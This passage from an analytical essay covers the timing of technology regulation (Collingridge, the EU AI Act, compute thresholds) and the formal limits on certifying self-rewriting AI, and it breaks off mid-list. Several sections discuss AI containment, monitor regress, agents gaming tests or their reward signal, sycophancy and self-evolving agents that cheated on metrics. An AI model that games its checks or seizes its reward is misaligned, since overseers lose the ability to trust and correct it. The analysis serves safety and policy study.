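Collingridge thought technologies become hard to change mainly because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. He called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling point out that he also described other obstacles, which later writers tend to overlook. Rival firms or countries may race to perfect one design instead of trying others. Experts may defend the technology they know, or one expert may dominate a field. In the 1930s, the findings of the top expert on lead set the wrong limit for safe exposure.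 Forecasts can also entrench a technology. An electricity company that fears a shortage builds more power stations than it expects to need. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more, so the high forecast comes true.

These problems are worse for large-scale technologies. Collingridge studied nuclear power, the space shuttle and large irrigation schemes, which take years to build and need a lot of capital and special infrastructure. Mistakes in such projects show up late and are very expensive to correct.

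He still thought some control was possible, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and costs little to undo. This favours many small units over a few large ones, and several technical options over one. By this standard, OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o was easy to reverse, but it did badly on scale because it went out to everyone almost at once.

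Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy concludes that Collingridge's approach needs predictions that Collingridge himself says can't be made. This objection is convincing for monitoring, which has to look for something in particular, but less so for reversal, because a company can keep the previous version of a model at a small, known cost without predicting any particular fault.

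New technologies also often do harm in familiar ways. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". A regulator can measure the smoke from a new kind of factory without understanding the process inside. The article finds that societies have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people react to a technology, and with technologies that are hard to define. It puts AI in the last group.

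### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded. It began relaxing them in 1979, as experience suggested the early fears had been exaggerated.

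Knowledge was very poor in the Asilomar case, since experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the restraint to strong means of control instead. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions, and the researchers formed a small, close network. They had no product on sale yet, so a pause would not hurt any customers. The article concedes that the decision to proceed may have been lucky. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain a technology early, but not that the restraint prevented a disaster.

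Governments managed to regulate chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) after decades of widespread use. Companies had sold them since the 1930s as safe chemicals for refrigerators, and later for spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

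Governments regulated CFCs late, but under favourable conditions. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, officials could define them exactly and count them, and companies could develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, and let governments tighten the cuts as the science improved. One family of substitutes turned out to warm the climate, and a 2016 amendment restricts those too.

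The damage was also reversible, though slowly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that letting controls lag and then catch up works only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly in the meantime.

The two cases refute the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control always comes too early or too late. In both, a fairly small group could act and had something definite to act on. As with making CFCs, few companies can train a frontier AI model. But nobody has a harmless substitute for such a model, and officials do not agree on what to count.

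### The pacing problem

The Collingridge dilemma concerns what people can know and change at each stage of a technology's life, so even a very fast legislature would face it. The pacing problem, as Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) define it in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, is a mismatch between how fast technology advances and how fast regulatory systems can respond. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) lists causes beyond the technology itself: people adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, while government has become more dysfunctional. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, adds rivalry between states. Governments regulate AI in the name of national security while trying to get ahead of one another, which makes it harder for them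 to learn from each other's rules.

In *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, Kusnezov and Jones (2017) suggest that ordinary regulation may never work for some technologies. In their view, a lasting treaty rests on a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. Negotiators discover this equilibrium rather than create it. They had a chance with nuclear weapons because so few countries could afford them. By contrast, hacking tools and gene editing are cheap, so many people can use them in many different ways and learn from one another.

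Their argument uses an existing model of learning in games. Each of *p* players has many strategies and gives each strategy a score. After every round, the player keeps a share (1 − α) of the old score and adds the payoff that the strategy earns against what the others are doing. The player then chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). So α measures how fast players forget, and β measures how strongly past success guides them. At β = 0 they choose at random. With many players, many strategies and randomly drawn payoffs, behaviour settles down only if, roughly,

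α/β ≥ √p, that is, β ≤ α/√p.

Suppose there are 10,000 players and α is 0.1. Then β has to be 0.001 or less, so players would have to ignore almost everything they had learned about what works. Kusnezov and Jones instead expect hackers to remember their successes and repeat them. Behaviour is then chaotic, and they conclude that the game has no equilibrium to reach through a treaty.

That conclusion is too strong. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has an equilibrium, though players may have to randomise to reach it. Chaos means that these learners never settle there, which is a problem for a treaty but doesn't show that no equilibrium exists. The model also draws payoffs at random, whereas people change real payoffs deliberately through fines, liability and better security. Kusnezov and Jones argue for their values of α and β but do not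 measure them. Regulators also rarely need behaviour to settle. Banks, for example, keep card fraud within tolerable limits although fraudsters constantly change their methods.

Kusnezov and Jones partly allow for this, noting that physicists can steady some chaotic systems with small, well-placed feedback. They are still right on the more modest point that rules based on agreement among a few parties lose force as a technology gets cheaper. For AI, such rules are more likely to work for the companies that train the largest models than for everyone who can download one.

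### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented test of timing in AI law. The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI by the risk of its uses. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and required transparency for some others. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can serve almost any use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states, had already worked on general-purpose AI, but the text it adopted a week later left the details to future legislation. Parliament added duties for the makers of such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties in November, and negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for the models in December. Currie and colleagues are right that ChatGPT sped up the talks on these models, but they also say at one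 point that generative AI "spurred" the Act, which cannot be right, since the proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties taking effect later. In July 2026 the EU moved several dates, as the table shows. The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start after July 2026 |
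|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI for child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| A supervised test scheme (sandbox) in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
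| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because the standards and national authorities they depend on weren't ready. The Act sets broad requirements and relies on technical standards for the details of how companies can meet them. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would apply the rules.

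The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025. They became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. The Commission had wanted those rules to start once the standards and other support were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose in 2027 between delaying the rules again and applying them without the standards.

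Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the EU's AI Act are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that delay doesn't fix this. But the new bans are more than cosmetic, and they responded to image generators that had spread since 2024.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which were in the first draft, will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Passing the Act took about half of that time and preparing to apply it took much of the rest, so a faster parliament would have solved only part of the pacing problem. By contrast, the chapter that negotiators added late is already in force. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to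 fine companies that break it.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

Lawmakers wanted stricter duties for the most capable models and chose to identify them by the amount of computation used in training. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The model's maker then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

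The threshold has two advantages. A company can estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and a number is harder to dispute than a word like "dangerous" or "advanced". However, regulators largely have to trust the figures that companies report.

Better algorithms make a fixed computation threshold less effective. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations and improved methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that needed 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only 5 × 10^24 in 2026. It would then fall below the threshold and face fewer duties, although it could do the same things. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that such progress soon makes any fixed number outdated.

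The threshold will also become too broad. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, but the threshold stays fixed at 10^25 operations. As more companies can afford that much computation, the presumption will cover models that are no longer close to the most advanced.

A threshold based on training computation can also miss abilities that come from computation during use. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Longer reasoning before each answer can also help, and neither method adds to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in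 one that computes more during use. A threshold of 10^25 would then cover only the first model. These figures are illustrative, and actual savings will vary by task. The threshold can also miss the gains of an agent that improves its own scaffold, since its model needs no further training.

In September 2024, six weeks after the EU's AI Act came into force, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

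The EU can correct the threshold in two ways. The Commission can designate a model that falls below it, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a protein model whose developers used about 10^24 operations. The Commission can also change the number without a new law, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act sets no formula for automatic updates, and it cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26. Raising it would exempt models that have fallen behind, but more of the efficient models would also fall below it, so no single number can fix both errors.

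### Five or six doublings

A rough calculation shows how far AI moved while the EU wrote the Act. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete about half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Act took 39.4 months from proposal to entry into force:

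39.4 ÷ 7 ≈ 5.6 doublings, and 2^5.6 ≈ 50.

On this trend, if an agent could handle one-minute tasks when the Commission published its proposal, its successor could handle tasks of about 50 minutes when the Act took effect. METR has also found that growth has been faster since 2024, with task length doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would double twice more in the eight months between the proposal of the Digital Omnibus and its entry into force.

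The figure does not show that the Act was 50 times out of date, because some rules, such as a ban on social scoring, work the same however long the tasks an agent can finish. The figure also depends on METR's choice of measure, which covers mainly software work, and a doubling in task length need not mean a doubling in harm. The calculation does not show whether a quicker law would have been better.

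### When waiting pays

If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, it would have had an AI law before ChatGPT appeared. That law would have classified systems by their intended use just before models with no particular intended use became widespread. The EU would then have had to amend the law at once or stretch its categories to fit these models. The delay let lawmakers see what they were regulating, though they still chose a threshold based only on training.

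The strongest argument for patience comes from Gervais, who holds in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* that efforts to regulate technologies still taking shape fail and multiply unintended consequences. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of early bans on cloning and stem-cell research, whose clumsy definitions scientists easily avoided as their methods advanced. An early rule can also become hard to remove, because companies build their products and compliance departments around it.

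But regulators learn little by waiting if nobody has to report what happens in the meantime, and waiting is a poor choice when the first serious error might be irreversible. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) makes a formal case for a middle course, allowing trials up to a fixed limit, when a technology's effects are highly uncertain. The limit caps the damage if the technology turns out badly. It also makes developers stop there even when the results are good, so someone has to be willing to raise it.

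The EU's delay in regulating hiring software is easier to defend than a delay for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, because an employer can usually stop using a biased program. But by December 2027, more employers will have bought hiring software and reorganised their recruitment around it, so they will have more reason to resist a rule that makes them change.

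## Can software that rewrites itself be certified safe in advance?

A regulator who could prove a program safe before anyone used it would not have to choose between acting in ignorance and acting too late. Such a proof, called a certificate, is finite, machine-checkable evidence that a program has a stated property. A certificate for an agent that rewrites itself would also have to cover versions nobody has written yet. Several papers argue that computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, makes this impossible. Most of their theorems are sound, but they rule out less than the papers' titles suggest.

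### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program is not enough, because one that has run for a million steps may stop at the next step or never stop.

Suppose a program called Checker could always predict correctly whether any program would eventually stop or loop for ever. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code, then loops for ever if Checker predicts it will stop and stops if Checker predicts it will loop. Checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Checker to a library catalogue that lists which books will have sequels. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up the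 entry for their own book and does the reverse.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no general method can establish whether a program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is longer than 100 lines, which anyone can check. "Never does harm" is a property of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it once somebody defines harm exactly.

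### A puzzle and a safe

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper's main rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. One program runs some other program until it stops, then opens the safe, so it breaks the rule exactly when the other program eventually stops.

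No general procedure can correctly determine, for every self-rewriting program, whether it is safe. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any given program stops. We would write a second program that simulates the first and, if the simulation ends, rewrites itself into something unsafe. The second program would then be unsafe exactly when the first one stops. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether every program stops, so no general procedure can determine whether every self-rewriting program is safe. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a reduction.

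Pérez-Acle's best example uses Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

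Goldbach's conjecture is still open, and *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on 4 December, treats it as unproved. But on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). Mathematicians had long known how to restate the hypothesis as a claim about every whole number, which a program can test one number at a time. By December it was therefore possible to certify a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample, which had been impossible in October, though the certificate would be very long. "Undecidable" means that no single method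 settles every case, but people may still settle any particular one.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the reduction to AI. They treat a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input. To contain it, a guard must decide whether running R on D would harm people, block the run if so, and allow it if not. They then construct a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program and harms people if that program stops. Deciding whether HaltHarm is harmful means solving the halting problem, so no guard can be right about every program. They conclude that containment is impossible.

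This conclusion depends on a very strict definition of containment, under which the guard must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Keeping the machine switched off would prevent all harm but would not count as containment, because it would also block harmless runs. Banks' fraud controls would fail the same standard, since every bank freezes some honest payments.

The theorem also has little to do with superintelligence. It requires only a program that can run any other program, and a web browser can do that. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that safety proofs work only for restricted programs, and that a machine meant to end poverty or epidemics can't be restricted that way. That may be true, but it is an engineering claim that their theorem does not prove.

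One of their own illustrations, the "busy beaver" problem, has since become a counterexample to the pessimistic reading. The problem asks which programs of a given size write the most symbols before stopping. It is undecidable in general, and in 2016 about 40 of the programs with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs settled all of them and published a machine-checked proof.

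### Breaches and compliance

Pérez-Acle asks what evidence can show about whether a program will ever open the safe. If it does, the gatekeeper can record the step at which this happened, and anyone can check the record by running the program to that step. But no finite record can show that the safe will stay shut forever. Given enough time, the gatekeeper can therefore identify every program that breaks the rule, but cannot certify every program that keeps it.

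Two other rules are worse in this respect.

| Rule | Can evidence expose every breach? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |

Two reports that match so far may differ on the next line, and a report that seems to have ended early may only be slow. A customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and an answer to one customer is no evidence that the next will get one.

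A longer list of approved programs would not solve the problem. Suppose a gatekeeper has a reliable method of checking certificates. Someone can write a program, only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking program, that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe only if it finds one. A reliable method can never accept such a certificate, because accepting it would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but has no certificate.

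A time limit makes every question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period and watch. But no shortcut works for all programs, since a program can run the shortcut on its own code and, if the verdict comes before time is up, do the opposite of what it predicts. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the limit itself. The finite memory of real computers helps only in principle, because even a machine with 300 bits of memory, less than a short text message needs, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

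Pérez-Acle concludes that evidence can show whether a program meets a requirement to do something visible, such as publish a signed statement before it acts, but cannot in general show whether it meets a requirement never to do something. A rule that forbids an operation therefore needs either a safeguard that blocks the operation while the program runs or an approval process that rejects some safe programs.

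### Will the next version be safe?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends these results to programs that change themselves. The paper treats self-modification as an operator that turns each version of a program into the next. It considers a wide class of operators for which the next version's behaviour depends only on the present version's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for this class, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step leaves its safety status unchanged. Rice's theorem applies because whether the status changes is itself a property of the present program's behaviour.

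The theorem does not support the paper's further claim that the question remains undecidable even for programs already known to be safe. In the paper's example, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and each rewrite produces a program that answers at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so the question is decidable for safe programs because the answer is always no.

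The claim is nevertheless true for other operators. Imagine a program that prints a greeting today and contains the code that will replace it tomorrow. The new code searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens a safe if it finds one. Today's version is harmless, but tomorrow's is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution. An algorithm that could judge every such program a day ahead would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

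Gumbau Mezquita also concludes, too strongly, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. A program might print a number and rewrite itself every night to print the next one. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof covers every version, because the original does not open the safe and each rewrite changes only the number. The same reasoning would cover a far more capable agent if its rewrites could not change the code that controls the safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the operator avoids the theorem but reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. The theorem does not establish how large that reduction would be.

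Gumbau Mezquita holds that when one AI supervises another, a supervisor weaker than the system it monitors will miss some violations, and one strong enough to catch them needs a supervisor of its own. Adding more supervisors still leaves the top one uncertified.

But the proof assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, and a company can freeze its supervisors. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. A program that checks proofs line by line can be short, fixed and open to public inspection, even if a far more capable system writes the proofs. A proof checker can therefore be the last supervisor in the chain, at least for changes that come with proofs. The regress remains a problem for a supervisor that relies on judgement, such as an AI model that reads another model's plans.

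Testing has limits too. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any planned series of finite tests, there is a series of program versions that passes every test and misbehaves on all other inputs. Building these versions requires knowing the tests in advance. A regulator who chose test inputs at random after receiving the program would catch them almost at once but probably miss a program that misbehaved on a single rare input.

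### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that must prove each rewrite is useful before making it. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that scores the machine's expected future rewards. The searcher works through candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. The machine makes a rewrite when the searcher proves that making it now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. A rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

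If the software leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof that rewriting now is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms.

A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a real machine would also run out of time on many provable ones. Practical self-editing agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their changes instead of proving them useful. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes recent coding agents that favour changes with higher benchmark scores.

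Proving that a rewrite is useful does not prove that it is safe. Schmidhuber's standard formulation defines utility as the expected sum of reward signals over the machine's remaining lifetime. If the axioms imply that taking control of the reward signal would increase that sum, the machine could find a valid proof in favour of doing so. The axioms about the environment must also be true, and whoever writes them faces Hayek's problem of knowing enough about the world.

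### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) identified another obstacle for a machine that approves its successors by proof. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language.

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

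A sound proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then φ is true". If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ". The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Together these give a proof in T of "if T proves S, then φ is true", which is S. T therefore proves S, and so, by the first step, it also proves φ.

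Suppose an agent, A, acts only when it has a proof in a formal system, T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster agent, B, that follows the same rule and also uses T. A cannot check B's future actions one by one, because B is meant to find actions A has not thought of. A therefore needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this guarantee for every action only if it also proves every action safe, including blowing up the laboratory, in which case its proofs cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

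An agent A that reasons in a formal system T can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, provided that T can prove the weaker system sound. But that successor could only approve one that reasons in a still weaker system, so agents meant to improve themselves would become worse at reasoning with each generation.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, so limits on memory and time do not remove the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the new agent search for proofs but not act. The old agent would check the proofs and decide what to do. The equivalent for a program that rewrites itself is to prevent it from changing part of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024)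 instead weakens the rules of logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows, which gives up some inferences that standard logics of knowledge and belief allow.

Another approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. Relying on probabilities is closer to how people trust one another, but small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving a property, the chance that it survives 1,000 rewrites is only about 37%.

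The obstacle arises only when an agent has to trust whatever its successor may prove. The agent could still establish a particular fact, such as that the hardware prevents its successor from writing to a certain disk.

### Machines built to stop

None of these theorems prevents anyone from certifying a particular program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that an algorithm can still answer the halting problem correctly for some programs. A program that prints a greeting and stops, for example, is clearly harmless. Programmers who want a certificate can limit themselves to programs for which proofs are possible.

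Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the systems always stop. A standard neural network always stops because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could try them all and have a "judge" program approve or reject each output. It is therefore decidable whether the network satisfies the judge, but trying every input is hardly practical. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, and the number of possible pictures has almost 1,900 digits.

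Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method: run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. This guarantees that everything the system produces passes the judge. Agents are harder to handle because they call a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. For this case, Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

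Gumbau Mezquita replies that this only moves the difficulty. Checking one fixed, finite machine is possible in principle, though it can take too long to be practical. But a self-modifying system might turn into any of infinitely many finite machines, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide every question about all of them. Gumbau Mezquita is right about the time needed, and Pérez-Acle's result about time limits supports this. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters less, because a company that knows how much memory its agent can use needs to consider only finitely many machines. Checking them all would still take far too long, so the company would need a proof based on how the agent is built.

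The title of Melo and colleagues' paper overstates what their method achieves. They concede that a machine that always stops may still be badly misaligned. They also concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge, and their guarantee is only as reliable as that judge.

### What a gatekeeper can still do

Pérez-Acle's last theorem concerns a gatekeeper who must admit every program people need and keep out every unsafe one. It shows that this is possible exactly when there is a checkable list that contains all the needed programs and none of the unsafe ones. The list may leave out any number of safe programs that nobody needs.

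The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, but it rejects any that its verifier cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones. Such caution can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of certain very small sizes and applied a crude rule that admits only machines that do not contain the forbidden operation. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

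Caution may have a smaller downside for an agent that rewrites itself. If the gatekeeper rejects a harmless update, the agent keeps its current version and loses only the improvement.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often random programs are unsafe, using 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. But when Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat each one, seven were wrong every time. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time limit gave the right answer.

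Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical", but does not claim that random programs resemble the ones AI agents write. The figures for random programs probably understate the difficulty of checking self-modifying agents. An agent that keeps only the versions of itself that pass a test will also keep any version that behaves well during the test and badly afterwards, even if nobody designed it to deceive a checker.

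### What a checked proof establishes

The main practical objection to proving programs correct is the labor required. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. AI may reduce that labor.

People can rely on that proof without trusting Claude, because Lean rejects any proof with a mistaken step. Here a much simpler program supervises the output of a capable system, which the argument about endless supervisors seems to rule out.

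Narrow claims about software are the easiest to prove. For example, a programmer might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error as long as its input stays below a set size. Limits like these make it possible to prove an answer to a question that is impossible to answer in general.

A proof may also establish something other than what its readers think. Karazoupis demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, where subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the target, this version requires their sum minus the target to equal 0. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 comes out as 0. All six checks correctly accepted the proof, because it is valid for the statement as written. But of the 999,998 even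 numbers that Karazoupis examined, 3 and 3 add up to only one, which is 6.

### Neural networks and the meaning of "safe"

These methods don't extend easily to the AI models themselves. The program that runs a large language model is fairly ordinary code, and someone could prove that it never crashes. But the model's answers depend on billions of weights that nobody wrote. Proofs about code build on explanations that programmers can usually give, such as why a loop ends or why a number stays within range, and nobody can explain most of a model's weights in a comparable way.

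Researchers have proved limited facts about small networks, for instance that no tiny change to the pixels of a given picture will change the label the network assigns. An equivalent proof for a language model would have to cover every request that means roughly the same as a given one, and "means roughly the same" has no exact definition.

"Safe" is even harder to define. A memory error is a precise event that a machine can recognise. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a dangerous program contains an explicit instruction to harm people, and Pérez-Acle describes the forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm". Real agents contain no such instruction. They send emails, move money and edit files, and the same email may be helpful or fraudulent depending on who receives it and what they believe. OpenAI's staff could recognise flattery in GPT-4o's answers but could not have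 defined it exactly enough for a proof.

Proofs can still cover the software around the model. A company could prove that an agent's payment tool never sends more than a fixed amount in a day, though the agent could still send a permitted amount to a fraudster. It could also prove that nothing the agent does can alter the code that installs its updates. Such certificates would remain valid however much the model's weights changed, as long as the protected code and the hardware it runs on stayed the same.

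## What happens when AI agents rewrite themselves?

Agents that rewrite their own code use tests to judge the changes, whereas the Gödel machine requires proofs. They therefore improve at whatever the tests measure. Researchers have found one agent that cheated on the metric used to score it, and others that became less careful about harm as they got better at their work.

### Propose, test, keep or discard

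Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, reduce self-modification to one rule. An agent does some work and uses the results to propose a changed version of itself. If the proposed version passes, it replaces the old one. If it fails, the old version stays or the agent revises the proposal. They warn that a program passing its tests is evidence about the program, not about the agent that wrote it. Showing that the agent has improved requires comparing the old and new versions on tasks that played no part in the change.

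Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the best-known example. It starts with one coding agent, a simple scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and the model's weights never change. Each round has five steps:

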